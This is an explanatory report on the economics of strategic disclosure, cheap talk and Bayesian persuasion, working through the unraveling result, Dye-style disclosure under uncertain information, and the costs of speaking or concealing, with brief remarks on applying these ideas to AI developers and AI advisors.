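# Strategic disclosure, cheap talk and Bayesian persuasion: what economic theory says about trusting interested sources

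## Senders, receivers and what a message can prove

Economists use the term strategic communication for situations in which one party knows something that another party needs for a decision, and also cares how the decision turns out. A firm selling shares knows more about its accounts than investors do, and a job applicant knows more about her own record than the employer does. The informed party has reason to choose its words for their effect, and the listener, knowing this, has to work out how much to believe. The subject is part of game theory, the study of decisions whose results also depend on what other people decide.

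Much of the theory goes back to a few papers from the early 1980s. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) analysed a salesman who can hide facts about his product but cannot misstate them, and Sanford Grossman published a closely related argument the same year. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied a better-informed sender, whose signal may be vague or noisy, and a receiver whose action determines how well both of them do. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked what a sender can achieve by choosing a test before anyone knows the result and then reporting the result, whatever it is.

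The same question now applies to artificial intelligence. An AI company knows more than its regulators and customers do about how its models behaved in testing, and its revenue depends partly on what they conclude. Advocates on each side of a dispute over AI policy choose which facts to put before legislators. AI systems also give advice. As Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Truthful AI Advisors*, a language model may summarise a CV or rank search results from information that its user never sees. The business that runs the model, meanwhile, wants purchases or engagement. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) likewise treats algorithmic advice as a problem of strategic communication as well as prediction.

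### The game

In a sender-receiver game, chance first determines the state of the world, which is the fact that matters for the decision, such as whether a defendant is guilty or how good a product is. The sender learns the state, but the receiver knows only how likely each state was to begin with. These starting probabilities are her prior. The sender then sends a message, and the receiver takes an action after hearing it. Each player gets a payoff, a number that measures how much he or she likes the outcome. In *Lecture 4* of an MIT economics course, Wolitzky (2024) writes the payoffs as u_S(a, θ) for the sender and u_R(a, θ) for the receiver, where a is the action and θ the state. The message appears in neither formula, so it affects payoffs only through what it leads the receiver to believe and therefore do.

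The running example in this report is a seller with an item whose quality, q, is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1 (a uniform distribution). He knows q, but the buyer does not. After hearing him, she names the price a that she will pay. She wants the price to match the quality, so her payoff is −(a − q)², which is 0 when the two are equal and falls as the gap between them grows. Her expected loss is the variance of q under her beliefs plus (a − the mean of q)². Only the last term depends on the price, so her best price is the average quality she expects. The seller's payoff is the price, so he wants her to believe that quality is high, just as much when it is low as when it is high.

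In Milgrom's own version of the sales encounter, the buyer faces a given price and decides how many units to purchase, and the salesman earns a commission that rises with the quantity. She buys more when she expects better quality, so the salesman's interest is the same as in the simpler version. If she could only take the item or leave it, the salesman would care only whether her belief about its quality was high enough for her to buy. Titova and Zhang (2025) study games of that kind in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*.

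### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, determines how a message changes the buyer's estimate. The arithmetic is easier to follow with two states than with a continuum. For *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019) ran laboratory experiments with an urn that holds two blue balls and one red. The receiver wants to guess the colour of the drawn ball correctly, while the sender wants her to guess red whatever its colour.

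Suppose, with numbers chosen here for the arithmetic, that the sender says "red" whenever the ball is red and also says it for one blue ball in four. In twelve draws, about four balls come out red and eight blue. The receiver hears "red" for all four red balls and for two of the blue ones. Four of those six reports are true, so on hearing "red" she should give the ball a probability of 2/3 of being red, up from a prior of 1/3. The revised figure is her posterior. As a formula:

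P(red | "red") = (1 × 1/3) ÷ (1 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 2/3) = 2/3

The numerator is the probability that the ball is red and the sender says so. The denominator is the total probability of hearing "red", which is 1/2. If the receiver hears "blue" instead, she can be certain that the ball is blue, because this sender never says "blue" when the ball is red. Her two possible posterior probabilities of red, 2/3 and 0, each occur half the time, and they average 1/3, which is her prior. The average always equals the prior when a receiver understands the sender's reporting habit and applies Bayes' rule, so her beliefs are right on average even though they can be wrong in a particular case.

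Suppose a receiver believes there is a 1/3 chance that a ball is red, and the sender says "red". If he would say that about every ball, her belief should stay at 1/3. If he would say it only about red balls, she can be certain the ball is red. The strength of the message as evidence therefore depends on what the sender would have said in the states that did not occur, which the receiver cannot observe.

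### Equilibrium

She can, however, reason about it, since she knows what the sender wants. But his best message depends on how she will react, and her reaction depends on what she thinks he is doing. Game theorists deal with this circularity by looking for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which consists of a strategy for each player and the receiver's beliefs after each message. The sender's strategy covers what he would say in each state, and the receiver's covers what she would do after each message. Wolitzky's definition has three conditions. In every state, the sender uses only messages that serve him best given her responses. After every message, the receiver takes the action that is best for her given her beliefs. Her beliefs after any message that the sender's strategy actually produces come from Bayes' rule.

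The urn example shows how to check a candidate equilibrium. A receiver with a posterior of 2/3 guesses red, so a sender who sees a blue ball gets the guess he wants only by saying "red". Nothing stops him from saying it every time, so he will not limit himself to saying it for one blue ball in four. That habit is therefore not an equilibrium if he picks his words after seeing the ball, and a receiver who took "red" to mean a 2/3 chance of red would be mistaken.

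The phrase "wherever it applies" is needed because the formula fails for messages that the sender's plan never produces. Such a message has probability zero, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. The receiver must still have some belief about what the message would mean, because her response to it determines whether the sender sticks to his plan. In one proposed equilibrium, for example, sellers of every quality say nothing and the buyer pays 0.5. Suppose one seller now announces, without proof, that his quality is 0.9. If the buyer would believe him and pay 0.9, every seller would make the same announcement and the proposed equilibrium would collapse. If she would still pay 0.5, or would pay less because she thinks worse of people who boast, no seller gains by speaking up.

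Some beliefs of this sort are implausible. Milgrom considered a buyer who plans to ignore every report and a salesman who therefore makes only empty ones. Neither can gain by changing plans alone, so the two plans form a Nash equilibrium, the older and weaker notion. But the buyer in this equilibrium would ignore even exact proof of quality, and Milgrom called such equilibria unnatural. Following David Kreps and Robert Wilson, he required that after any report, expected or not, the buyer form a conjecture consistent with the report and purchase what is best for her given that conjecture. In the running example, a seller who unexpectedly proves that his quality is 0.9 must then receive 0.9. He prefers that to 0.5, so silence by everyone is no longer an equilibrium when proof is available. This is the first step in the argument for full revelation.

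Titova and Zhang include the same requirement as the fourth condition in their definition of equilibrium. After a message that proves something, the receiver may consider possible only the states that the message allows. If a seller unexpectedly proves that his quality is "at least 0.6", she has to place it between 0.6 and 1, but she might settle on 0.8, the middle of the range, or on 0.6, the bottom. In Milgrom's example, a buyer told that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard might infer that it does not exceed the standard by much.

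### Three assumptions about messages

Models of these games differ mainly in what the sender is allowed to say and when he must decide how to say it.

The salesman in Milgrom's paper has verifiable evidence, information that he can withhold but cannot fake. Titova and Zhang make this precise by treating a message as a set of states and letting the sender use only sets that contain the true state. A seller of quality 0.7 can prove that it is exactly 0.7, at least 0.6, or between 0.2 and 0.9. He can also say nothing, which amounts to "between 0 and 1", but he cannot say "at least 0.8". Proof is possible because sellers of different quality have different messages available to them. Milgrom had in mind products that a salesman can demonstrate and markets with truth-in-advertising laws. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom 2008) gives the everyday example of a firm that offers shares to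 the public and shows investors an audited financial statement.

Cheap talk is the opposite extreme. Messages are free to send, non-binding and impossible to verify, so every sender can send every message. A seller of quality 0.3 can claim "0.95" as easily as a seller of quality 0.95 can. A shop assistant's remark that a jacket suits a customer is cheap talk. Her words may still be informative, since she might have said something else about a worse jacket, but the customer has only her motives to go on. Hasani Balyani and colleagues consider this the right model for advice from language models, because language models give advice after seeing the relevant input and cannot commit to a reporting policy that an outsider has verified.

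In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the sender commits to a way of testing and reporting before the result is known. He need not know more than the receiver at that point. Suppose the seller has not yet learned his item's quality and sends it to a laboratory that will pass anything above 0.6 and fail the rest. The buyer knows the pass mark and sees the result. After a pass she expects a quality halfway between 0.6 and 1 and pays 0.8; after a fail she pays 0.3. The seller could have chosen another pass mark, but he cannot alter or hide the result. Clinical trials come close to this. Major medical journals will consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it publicly before enrolling the first patient, and Kamenica and Gentzkow note that a departure from the registered design invalidates the study.

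Commitment also changes what the receiver has to work out for herself. According to *Information Bargaining* (2025), a receiver under cheap talk does not know the sender's reporting scheme in advance, and the scheme enters only through equilibrium analysis. A sender with commitment announces his scheme and then follows it, so the habit that failed in the urn example now works. If the sender commits before the draw to say "red" for one blue ball in four, he cannot drop the plan when a blue ball appears, and the receiver can correctly put the chance of red at 2/3.

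Many real cases fall in between. Fréchette and colleagues designed their experiment to vary verifiability and commitment separately. The sender publicly chooses a reporting plan, and the message follows it with a known probability ρ. Otherwise, the sender sees the ball and may privately revise the message. When ρ = 1, the sender is fully committed. When ρ = 0, the game is cheap talk if he can misreport the colour, or Grossman and Milgrom's disclosure game if he can only hide it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) takes another middle course, letting the sender lie but penalising him for messages that are far from the truth. Michael Spence's 1973 model of education is less closely related. In it, a degree can persuade an employer that a worker is able because it costs able workers less to get than it costs less able ones.

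### Two benchmarks

A message can convey anything from full information to none. Under full revelation the buyer learns q and pays exactly that, while with no information she pays 0.5 for everything. Wolitzky calls an equilibrium fully revealing if no two states ever share a message, and babbling if the sender's message does not depend on the state.

The buyer prefers full revelation, which reduces her average squared error to 0, compared with 1/12, or about 0.083, when she has no information. Sellers receive an average price of 0.5 in both cases, because that is the average quality, but full revelation changes how the money is divided among them. A seller of quality 0.9 gets 0.4 more than he would if buyers knew nothing, and a seller of quality 0.2 gets 0.3 less. With the laboratory test, which has its pass mark at 0.6, a single pass-or-fail result reduces the buyer's average squared error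 to about 0.023, which is 72 per cent less than with no information.

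## The unraveling result: why silence is read as bad news

If a seller could prove the quality of his item at no cost but says nothing, the buyer has a reason to think badly of it, because a seller with a good item would have shown her the proof. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, economists showed that, under certain assumptions, this suspicion leads all sellers except those with the worst items to reveal what they know, and the buyer ends up as well informed as the seller. The chain of inferences behind this result is called unraveling.

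The background to the result is George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of markets for "lemons", or bad used cars. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad offer the price of an average one, so owners of good cars prefer to keep them. Viscusi (1978), in *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification*, considered what happens if sellers with above-average products can obtain a certificate of quality instead of leaving the market. His examples came from labour markets, and he described certification as a process that "unravels from the top down". Hart and Grossman (1980), in *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids*, studied the stock market, where the law may require a bidder trying to buy up a company's shares to state his purpose. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, extended the argument to sellers in general and added a result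 about warranties. Milgrom reached the same conclusion for a salesman who has several facts about his product and can leave out any of them. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, credit the result to these four later papers.

Grossman deliberately chose a hard case. He thought it fairly obvious that good sellers would set themselves apart if many were competing, so he assumed a monopolist, such as the only maker of a new product. Buyers have never dealt with this seller before and never will again, so he has no reputation to protect and they have no experience to go on. They can still work out what his silence means because they know what he wants.

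### From 0.5 down to 0

Suppose that the seller in the running example can either prove his exact quality or stay silent. If the buyer thinks that sellers of every quality stay silent, she expects a quality of 0.5 from a silent seller and pays 0.5. Every seller above 0.5 then does better by proving his quality. Once they do, only sellers between 0 and 0.5 stay silent, and their average quality is 0.25. At that price, sellers between 0.25 and 0.5 also prefer to prove their quality, and the average falls to 0.125. Jiang's *Module 4* works through the same numbers for accounting students, using a manager who is selling a firm. The price a silent seller gets halves at each step. A seller of quality 0.01 stays silent until the seventh step, when that price drops to about 0.008.

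All of this is reasoning that the players can do before anyone speaks, and the equilibrium is the point where it ends. Let P be the price that the buyer pays a silent seller. She cannot tell silent sellers apart, so P is the same for all of them. Sellers with quality above P speak, and those below P do not. The silent qualities are then spread evenly between 0 and P, with an average of P/2. Since the buyer pays the average, P = P/2, which is true only if P = 0. For other distributions the condition is

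P = E[q | q ≤ P]

where the right-hand side is the average quality among sellers at or below P. An average can equal the highest value in a group only if there is nothing lower in the group, so P has to be the lowest quality there is.

In this equilibrium, even a seller whose item has quality 0.2 proves it, because sellers with better items disclose theirs and silence would earn him nothing. He would do better if no seller could prove quality.

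The argument does not depend on the steps or on the uniform distribution. If a group of sellers all stay silent and their qualities differ, the buyer pays each of them the group's average value. The seller with the best item would get more by proving its quality, so he would not stay silent. In equilibrium, therefore, all silent sellers must have the same quality.

Milgrom's proof compares averages. Any seller can get a price equal to his quality by proving it, so in equilibrium no seller accepts less. The buyer's estimates are right on average, so the average price over all sellers equals the average quality, which is 0.5 here. If any seller got more than his quality, the average price would exceed the average quality, so each seller receives exactly what his item is worth, whatever he says.

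### Vague but true statements

The last clause matters because sellers can do more than prove their exact quality or stay silent. A seller might say, truthfully, that his quality is "at least 0.4". A trusting buyer would assume the midpoint between 0.4 and 1 and pay 0.7. At that price, sellers above 0.7 would rather prove their exact quality, so the statement can come only from sellers between 0.4 and 0.7, whose average is 0.55. Sellers above 0.55 then prove their quality too, and the average falls to 0.475. Each round halves the excess over 0.4, so the buyer can only read the statement as meaning 0.4.

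Grossman illustrates this with a closed box that could hold up to 100 apples. A seller who says the box holds at least six apples must have exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. A seller who says nothing has an empty box, since with three apples he could have said "at least three". The same reasoning works when a statement leaves a few separate possibilities. If a seller proves only that his quality is 0.3, 0.6 or 0.7, the buyer can rule out 0.7, because a seller with that quality would have proved it. She can then rule out 0.6 for the same reason, which leaves 0.3.

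Milgrom called this attitude extreme scepticism. The buyer applies it to each missing item separately. Grossman mentions several facts that a doctor could easily verify for a patient, such as his medical school, his class standing and the number of malpractice suits against him. A patient who hears about the school and class standing but not the lawsuits should suspect there are a great many.

A seller loses nothing by being vague if he makes the strongest statement he truthfully can. If his item has quality 0.4, he can say "at least 0.4", because the buyer will take it to mean 0.4. A seller whose item has quality 0.8 could truthfully say the same thing, but he would get only half of what his item is worth. He has no reason to say it, so the buyer is right to read "at least 0.4" as 0.4.

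### What the argument assumes

Unraveling requires that evidence exists and that the buyer can check it. Grossman's example of a claim that buyers can't check is a doctor saying he is the best ulcer doctor in the world. Nobody can easily verify this, and a patient might need four years of medical training to follow a full account of his research. If no seller can prove anything, good and bad sellers are equally silent, so buyers learn nothing from silence and the lemons problem returns.

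A warranty can sometimes stand in for the missing proof. A buyer may be unable to judge how well a car is built, but anyone can see whether it has broken down. Suppose the car is worth $10,000 to her if it runs and $4,000 if it breaks down. With a warranty that pays $6,000 after a breakdown, she gets $10,000 in value either way, so she will pay up to $10,000 without knowing anything about quality. Now suppose a firm offers her the car for $9,000 with no warranty. If its cars broke down one time in ten, it could have earned $9,400 on average by selling with the warranty, so it would not have made this offer. Only a firm whose cars break down more than one time in six earns more by selling at $9,000 without the warranty, and a car like that is worth less than $9,000 to her, so she should refuse.

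In Grossman's model the same reasoning rules out every offer short of a full warranty. Buyers never find out how good the product is, but with a full warranty they don't need to. Grossman admitted some surprise that real sellers do not use warranties more. For instance, people can buy theft insurance, but not from the firm that sells them a burglar alarm.

The buyer must also know that the seller has the evidence. Milgrom assumed, in effect, that a salesman can prove the statement "I have reported everything I know". Without that assumption, a silent seller may not know his quality, and the buyer can no longer conclude that it is 0. Daniel Seidmann and Eyal Winter made a similar assumption in 1997 when they studied senders with more complicated preferences. *Full Revelation of Information in Sender-Receiver Games of Persuasion* extends their analysis to senders who can certify only part of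 what they know.

The unraveling result requires disclosure to be free. If proof costs 0.1, a seller of quality 0.05 loses money by disclosing, even if silence would earn him nothing. Some sellers then stay silent because of the cost, and the buyer is too pessimistic if she assumes that every silent seller has the lowest possible quality.

Unraveling requires the buyer to draw the inference and the seller to expect her to. If buyers kept paying 0.5 for silent items, every seller below 0.5 would stay silent and receive more than his item was worth. Even a minority of such buyers is enough to stop the unraveling before it is complete. Suppose one buyer in five takes silence to mean 0.5 and the others interpret it correctly, but the seller cannot tell which kind he faces. A silent seller then receives about 0.17 on average, so sellers whose items are worth less than that stay silent. Jin and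 colleagues regard it as a strong assumption that buyers will draw the correct inference and sellers will expect them to, and the receivers in their laboratory experiments were not sceptical enough to meet it.

Lastly, unraveling requires every seller to strictly gain when the buyer raises her estimate of his product's quality. This fails if the buyer only decides whether to buy at a fixed price, because a seller whose vague claim already secures the sale gains nothing by being more precise.

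### More general conditions

Most of the later theory is about this last assumption and about how much evidence is enough. *Strategic Information Revelation* (Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura, 1990) studies games in which players with private information can make certifiable statements to one another before they act. The players might be two firms deciding how much to produce. Each wants its rival to believe that its own costs are low, because the rival will then produce less. The paper gives sufficient conditions for the players to reveal everything.

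*Certifiable Pre-Play Communication* (Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet, 2014) explains that the main condition is monotonicity. This means that the possible facts about a player, which game theorists call his types, can be ranked so that he always does better when others believe his type is higher. Each type then needs only evidence that rules out all lower types, rather than exact proof. A seller of quality 0.4, for example, only needs to prove that his quality is at least 0.4. A bank statement is this kind of evidence because it proves that a person has at least the balance shown, but he may have more elsewhere.

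Hagenbach and colleagues replace monotonicity with the weaker requirement that every message have a worst case, meaning a type that no other possible sender of that message would want to pass for. If the receiver attributes the message to that type, no sender gains by using the message to hide their own type. In the seller example, the worst case is always the lowest quality that the message allows.

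Some games have no worst case, meaning no interpretation of silence that would lead every sender to disclose. Suppose a footballer always takes penalties to the same side. If he shoots left, he wants the goalkeeper to expect a shot to the right, and vice versa. Whatever the goalkeeper infers from silence, at least one of the two types of player would rather stay silent than prove where he shoots.

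These conditions guarantee that a fully revealing equilibrium exists, but other equilibria may exist too. Wu (2022), in *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure*, shows when full disclosure is the only possible outcome. The sender must be able to prove any true statement and must always prefer a higher action from the receiver. The receiver must have diminishing marginal utility, so each further increase in the action does less for her than the one before. The seller example meets all these conditions.

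Wu also shows that people can misrepresent themselves when the evidence is too coarse. In one of his examples, a job applicant is a financial analyst, an accountant or unskilled, and would prefer the finance job whichever he is. A degree proves that he has a skill but not which one, so an analyst cannot prove that he is not an accountant. Even in the equilibrium that is best for both sides, some accountants present themselves as analysts.

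### The argument against compulsory disclosure

Grossman concluded in 1981 that if sellers reveal everything voluntarily, a law requiring disclosure adds nothing. Supporters of compulsory disclosure argued that sellers withhold facts that would cost almost nothing to reveal, because they want to mislead buyers. Grossman replied that rational buyers make this unprofitable. When information and warranties are costless to provide, he wrote, "there is no role for government intervention to encourage disclosure". He did not extend the argument to laws against fraud, which make it illegal for sellers to lie.

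He also thought that broad disclosure laws could do harm. American securities law requires a company that issues new shares to disclose every fact material to a purchaser. If something later goes wrong, buyers can sue, alleging that the company left out a material fact, and search its records for evidence. A company that expects this publishes an enormous amount in advance, some of it irrelevant, and leaves investors with the burden of interpreting it. The disclosures may become so noisy that they no longer reveal quality, even though the company could have disclosed the facts that matter at no cost.

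Grossman did see an advantage in a broad duty to disclose when buyers do not know what to ask. So many things can be wrong with a house that vouching for each feature would be expensive for the seller. A law can instead require him to report only the defects he knows about. Grossman also asked readers to view his policy conclusion with "extreme caution", because the theorem does not hold when disclosure is costly.

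The result also supports a milder policy, in which the government makes disclosure cheap and verifiable but lets sellers choose whether to disclose. According to Jin and colleagues, it has inspired standardised information displays, certification agencies and truth-in-advertising laws. Some cities send restaurants a hygiene scorecard that they may post on the door. Most restaurants do not post their grades unless the law requires it, although the theory predicts that nearly all would and that diners would assume the worst about the rest. Similarly, most food in grocery shops carried no nutritional information until that became compulsory. These cases count against relying on voluntary disclosure, but they do not show which assumption failed, since costs, strategic motives and customers who infer nothing from a missing card could all produce the same pattern.

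## When silence stays ambiguous: costs and doubt about what the sender knows

A diner who sees no hygiene card on a restaurant's door may wonder whether the owner is hiding a bad grade or still waiting for an inspection. Other sellers stay silent because proof is expensive. The unraveling argument excludes both possibilities, but models that include them show how much a buyer should lower their estimate of a silent seller's quality.

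### Sellers who may have nothing to show

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers are reluctant to publish facts that would not harm their firms. An annual earnings forecast, for example, may move the share price without changing what the firm will earn. His explanation was that investors do not know whether the manager has any information. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, extended the model.

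In the running example, suppose the seller knows his item's quality with probability p. If he knows it, he can prove it or stay silent. If he does not, he has to stay silent, and he cannot prove his ignorance. The buyer knows p but not whether the seller knows the quality.

When p = 0.75, a quarter of sellers are ignorant, and their items are worth 0.5 on average. If the buyer thought that only these sellers were silent, she would pay 0.5 after silence. Informed sellers with quality below 0.5 would then stay silent too, which would bring the average in the silent group down to 0.35. At that price, informed sellers between 0.35 and 0.5 would rather speak, and the average would fall again, to about 0.334. It never falls below 1/3, because the silent group always includes the ignorant sellers.

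To find the threshold t for any p, note that the silent group has two parts. Ignorant sellers have weight 1 − p and an average quality of 1/2. Informed sellers below t have weight pt and an average quality of t/2. The buyer therefore pays a silent seller

P = [(1 − p) × 1/2 + pt × t/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + pt]

A seller exactly at the threshold must do equally well by speaking and by staying silent, so P = t. Substituting this gives pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0. If s stands for the square root of 1 − p, the positive solution is

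t = s / (1 + s)

This is both the disclosure threshold and the quality the buyer expects after silence. She hears nothing with probability s, and a fraction 1 − s of silent sellers are hiding something.

| Chance that the seller knows his quality (p) | Threshold, and expected quality after silence | Sellers who stay silent | Silent sellers who are hiding something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
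| 0.75 | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

The more certain a buyer is that the seller knows the product's quality, the more silence suggests that the quality is bad. But even a 1 per cent chance that the seller knows nothing allows informed sellers in the bottom 9 per cent of quality to hide by staying silent. The same doubt applies to AI developers, since outsiders may not know whether a company that reports no result for a test ever ran it.

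Ignorant sellers lose money because buyers can't tell them apart from sellers who are hiding something. When p = 0.75, the ignorant sellers' items are worth 0.5 on average but sell for 0.33. Sellers who are hiding something get the same price for items worth 0.17 on average.

The result does not depend on the uniform distribution. In Jiang's lecture notes, the threshold solves an equation that, with p as the chance of being informed, reads

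(1 − p)(μ − t) = p ∫₀ᵗ F(x) dx

Here μ is the average quality and F(x) is the share of sellers with quality below x. As t rises, the left side falls and the right side grows, so they meet at exactly one threshold, which is always below μ. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) point out in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* that the receiver thinks worse of silence at this threshold than at any other. Silence would look better if fewer sellers hid, because the silent group would lose members below its average, and also if more hid, because it would gain members above its average.

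The model also predicts when managers will disclose. Investors become more certain that a manager knows the year's earnings as the announcement date approaches, so, as Jiang notes, he becomes more likely to release bad news early. Bad news from another source can also prompt disclosure. With p = 0.75, a seller of quality 0.25 stays silent because silence earns him 0.33. If the buyer then learns from another source that the quality is below 0.5, silence earns only 0.17, so the seller proves that it is 0.25. Jung and Kwon suggest that when a manager responds to bad news by revealing that things are not as bad as people feared, investors can detect that he had been withholding information.

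### Expecting more evidence

In Dye's model, sellers have complete proof or none. A prosecutor might have a DNA result, one or more witnesses, or both, so a single number such as p cannot describe what a juror expects him to have. Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, worked out exactly which changes in a receiver's expectations make her more sceptical. She counts as more sceptical only if her decision is no better for the sender than before, whatever evidence he has and whatever her own preferences are.

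His condition compares pairs of evidence collections, A and B, where a sender who has A could pass for one who has B by leaving something out. Let f and g be the probabilities that two receivers assign to each collection. The first receiver expects more evidence than the second if, for every such pair,

f(A) × g(B) ≥ f(B) × g(A)

In other words, she considers the fuller collection more likely, relative to the thinner one, than the other receiver does. Rappoport proved that the sender then does no better with her than with the other receiver. Conversely, he proved that if both receivers consider the same collections possible and the sender never does better with the first receiver, then the first receiver must expect more evidence in this sense. Both results concern the equilibrium that is best for the receiver. In Dye's model, the fuller collection is proof of any quality that the seller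 might be able to prove, and the thinner one is no proof, so an increase in p meets the condition.

A juror who expects more evidence on average than another is not necessarily more sceptical after every message. Suppose one juror thinks that the prosecutor has zero, one or two documents with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, while another thinks the probabilities are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The second juror expects more documents, 1.1 on average compared with 1. But if the prosecutor produces one document, the first juror has more reason to suspect that he is hiding another, because she thought he was twice as likely to have two as to have one. For the second juror, the ratio was only four to three. The second juror has more reason for suspicion if he produces nothing, because she thought it less likely that he had no documents.

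The theorem applies even when additional evidence is unfavourable to the sender. In one of Rappoport's examples, a witness who places the defendant at the scene at about 8 am helps the prosecution. A second witness who reports seeing the same crime at about 11 am ruins the case, so a prosecutor with both statements would like to hide one.

Rappoport uses his result to explain the "CSI effect", named after a television series about forensic investigators. Donald Shelton and colleagues found that jurors who knew more about forensics were less likely to convict on the same evidence. Such jurors may expect more evidence to exist and blame the prosecutor for what is missing, so the prosecutor does better with jurors who expect little evidence. A sender also benefits if the receiver thinks he may be an honest type who always reveals everything. She then has less reason to suspect concealment when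 he shows little evidence, even if he is choosing what to show.

### The cost of speaking

Silence can also stay ambiguous when everyone knows the seller is informed, if proof is expensive. Jovanovic modelled this for sellers of goods in *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (1982), and in 1983 Robert Verrecchia did the same for firms reporting to investors.

Suppose that every seller knows his quality and that proving it costs c. A seller at the threshold t gets t − c if he speaks. If he stays silent he gets the average quality of the silent group, which is t/2. Setting these equal gives

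t = 2c

If proof costs 0.1, the bottom fifth of sellers therefore stay silent, and the buyer pays each of them 0.1. A seller of quality 0.19 gets little more than half of what his item is worth, but proving its quality would leave him with only 0.09. The threshold is twice the cost because each seller who drops out raises the average quality of the silent group, which makes silence more attractive. If proof costs 0.5 or more, no seller discloses. According to Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, Verrecchia later showed that firms with more precise information have a lower threshold, because withholding it harms them more.

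One disclosure cost is the expense of preparing evidence, as when a firm in a lawsuit pays lawyers to sort and redact its documents. Often the larger cost comes from how other people use the information. Kartik and colleagues mention a drinks company whose list of ingredients would give away its recipe. Simmons (2018), in a Stanford article on disclosure, adds customers who resent a high price once they learn the profit margin, and an oil company that has made a discovery in an environmentally sensitive area. Verrecchia's own example was Chrysler, where the car workers' union became less willing to make concessions after the chairman announced that the company's fortunes had improved. Christina Zhu notes in slides on Verrecchia's paper that costs of this kind may shrink as information ages, which could explain some delays in financial reporting.

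Disclosure costs also weaken the case for maximising disclosure. When disclosure costs 0.1, four in five sellers pay it, an average of 0.08 across all sellers. The average price is still 0.5, so sellers as a group would be better off if none of them could prove their quality. This calculation leaves out any use buyers have for the information, but Jovanovic concluded that markets produce too much disclosure even when the information has social value. He found no support for compulsory disclosure and thought the government should instead subsidise sales without disclosure. He warned that these results seemed to depend on special features of his model, particularly the assumption that sellers cannot misrepresent quality.

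### The cost of being found out

Hiding information can also be costly, because an auditor or whistle-blower may expose it or it may come out by accident. In January 2015 the US road safety regulator fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years. Kartik and colleagues treat disclosure and concealment costs as opposites and show that, with one sender, only the difference between them matters. Rival senders change how these costs work, as the discussion of competing advocates will show.

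If all sellers are informed and proof is free, unraveling is complete and a penalty for concealment has no effect. The penalty matters when some sellers are ignorant. With p = 0.75 again and a penalty of 0.1 for hiding a known quality, the threshold t must equal the price after silence minus 0.1. This lowers t from 0.33 to 0.24, so sellers with qualities between those values now reveal bad news they would otherwise have hidden. The buyer pays slightly more after silence, 0.34 instead of 0.33, because a silent seller is now more likely to be ignorant.

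Buyers think better of silent sellers when more of the informed ones disclose, which makes it hard to get sellers to disclose the worst news. If every informed seller disclosed, only uninformed sellers would stay silent, and buyers would pay them 0.5. A seller who knew an item was worthless would then hide this unless the penalty were at least 0.5.

In *No news is good news*, Marinovic and Varas (2016) model how this problem develops over time. A firm's value starts high but can drop, and only the manager sees the drop. The share price equals the probability that the value is still high, so it gradually falls from 1 as the silence continues. Proving good news is costly, but admitting bad news is free. If the value is low, the news may also leak from another source, and a manager who was hiding it then faces a penalty.

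In equilibrium, a manager with bad news confesses at random. If investors were certain he would confess at once, they would take silence as proof that all was well and bid the price up to 1, and he would then prefer to keep quiet. When the damage is lasting and good news is expensive to prove, he starts to confess at random once the price falls to μθ, where μ is the rate at which hidden bad news leaks and θ is the expected penalty when it does. At that price, his gain from another day of silence equals the expected penalty for it. For instance, if news leaks at a rate of 0.5 a year and the penalty is 0.8, the price drifts down to 0.4 and stays there until he confesses or the news gets out. A manager who thinks the firm may recover waits longer, hoping he will never have to report the problem.

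Because managers sometimes volunteer bad news, a firm with good news can stay silent and save the cost of proving it. Marinovic and Varas found that managers can be better off under a severe threat of litigation than under none. In their model with a whistle-blower who chooses how hard to investigate, some concealment always remains however large the penalty, because nobody would investigate firms that never hid anything.

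Some penalties for hiding information can reduce disclosure. Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, considered a seller who pays the buyer damages in proportion to how much she overpaid. A seller at the threshold barely overcharges her by hiding, so he risks almost nothing. Buyers will also pay more for an item whose seller is silent, since they may get some money back. In the running example with p = 0.75, if a hiding seller has an even chance of being caught and then pays damages equal to the overpayment, the threshold rises from 0.33 to 0.39, so larger damages produce less disclosure. A fixed fine paid to the government does not have this problem.

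Evidence on how shareholder lawsuits affect disclosure is mixed, as one would expect if they can make both speaking and silence costly. The American Accounting Association describes a study of a court decision whose effect depended on how many of a firm's shares traded on foreign exchanges. Firms with more such shares cut back further on earnings forecasts after the decision, which the researchers took as evidence that the threat of litigation encourages disclosure. However, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Risks of Disclosure* (2015) reports findings that litigation costs rose after firms made disclosures under a 1995 American law on securities lawsuits, and suggests that the law may have discouraged disclosure. A model by Schantl and Wagenhofer (2023), in which a lower risk of litigation leads firms to disclose less very bad news but more mildly bad news, helps explain the conflicting results.

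### When an independent test is coming

In Dye's original model, the sellers who stay silent are those with bad news or no news. If an outsider is about to test the product, the best sellers may stay silent as well, because they expect the test to reveal their quality. *Inside and outside information* (Quigley and Walther, 2017) studies this with banks facing a stress test, in which a regulator assesses whether a bank could survive a crisis.

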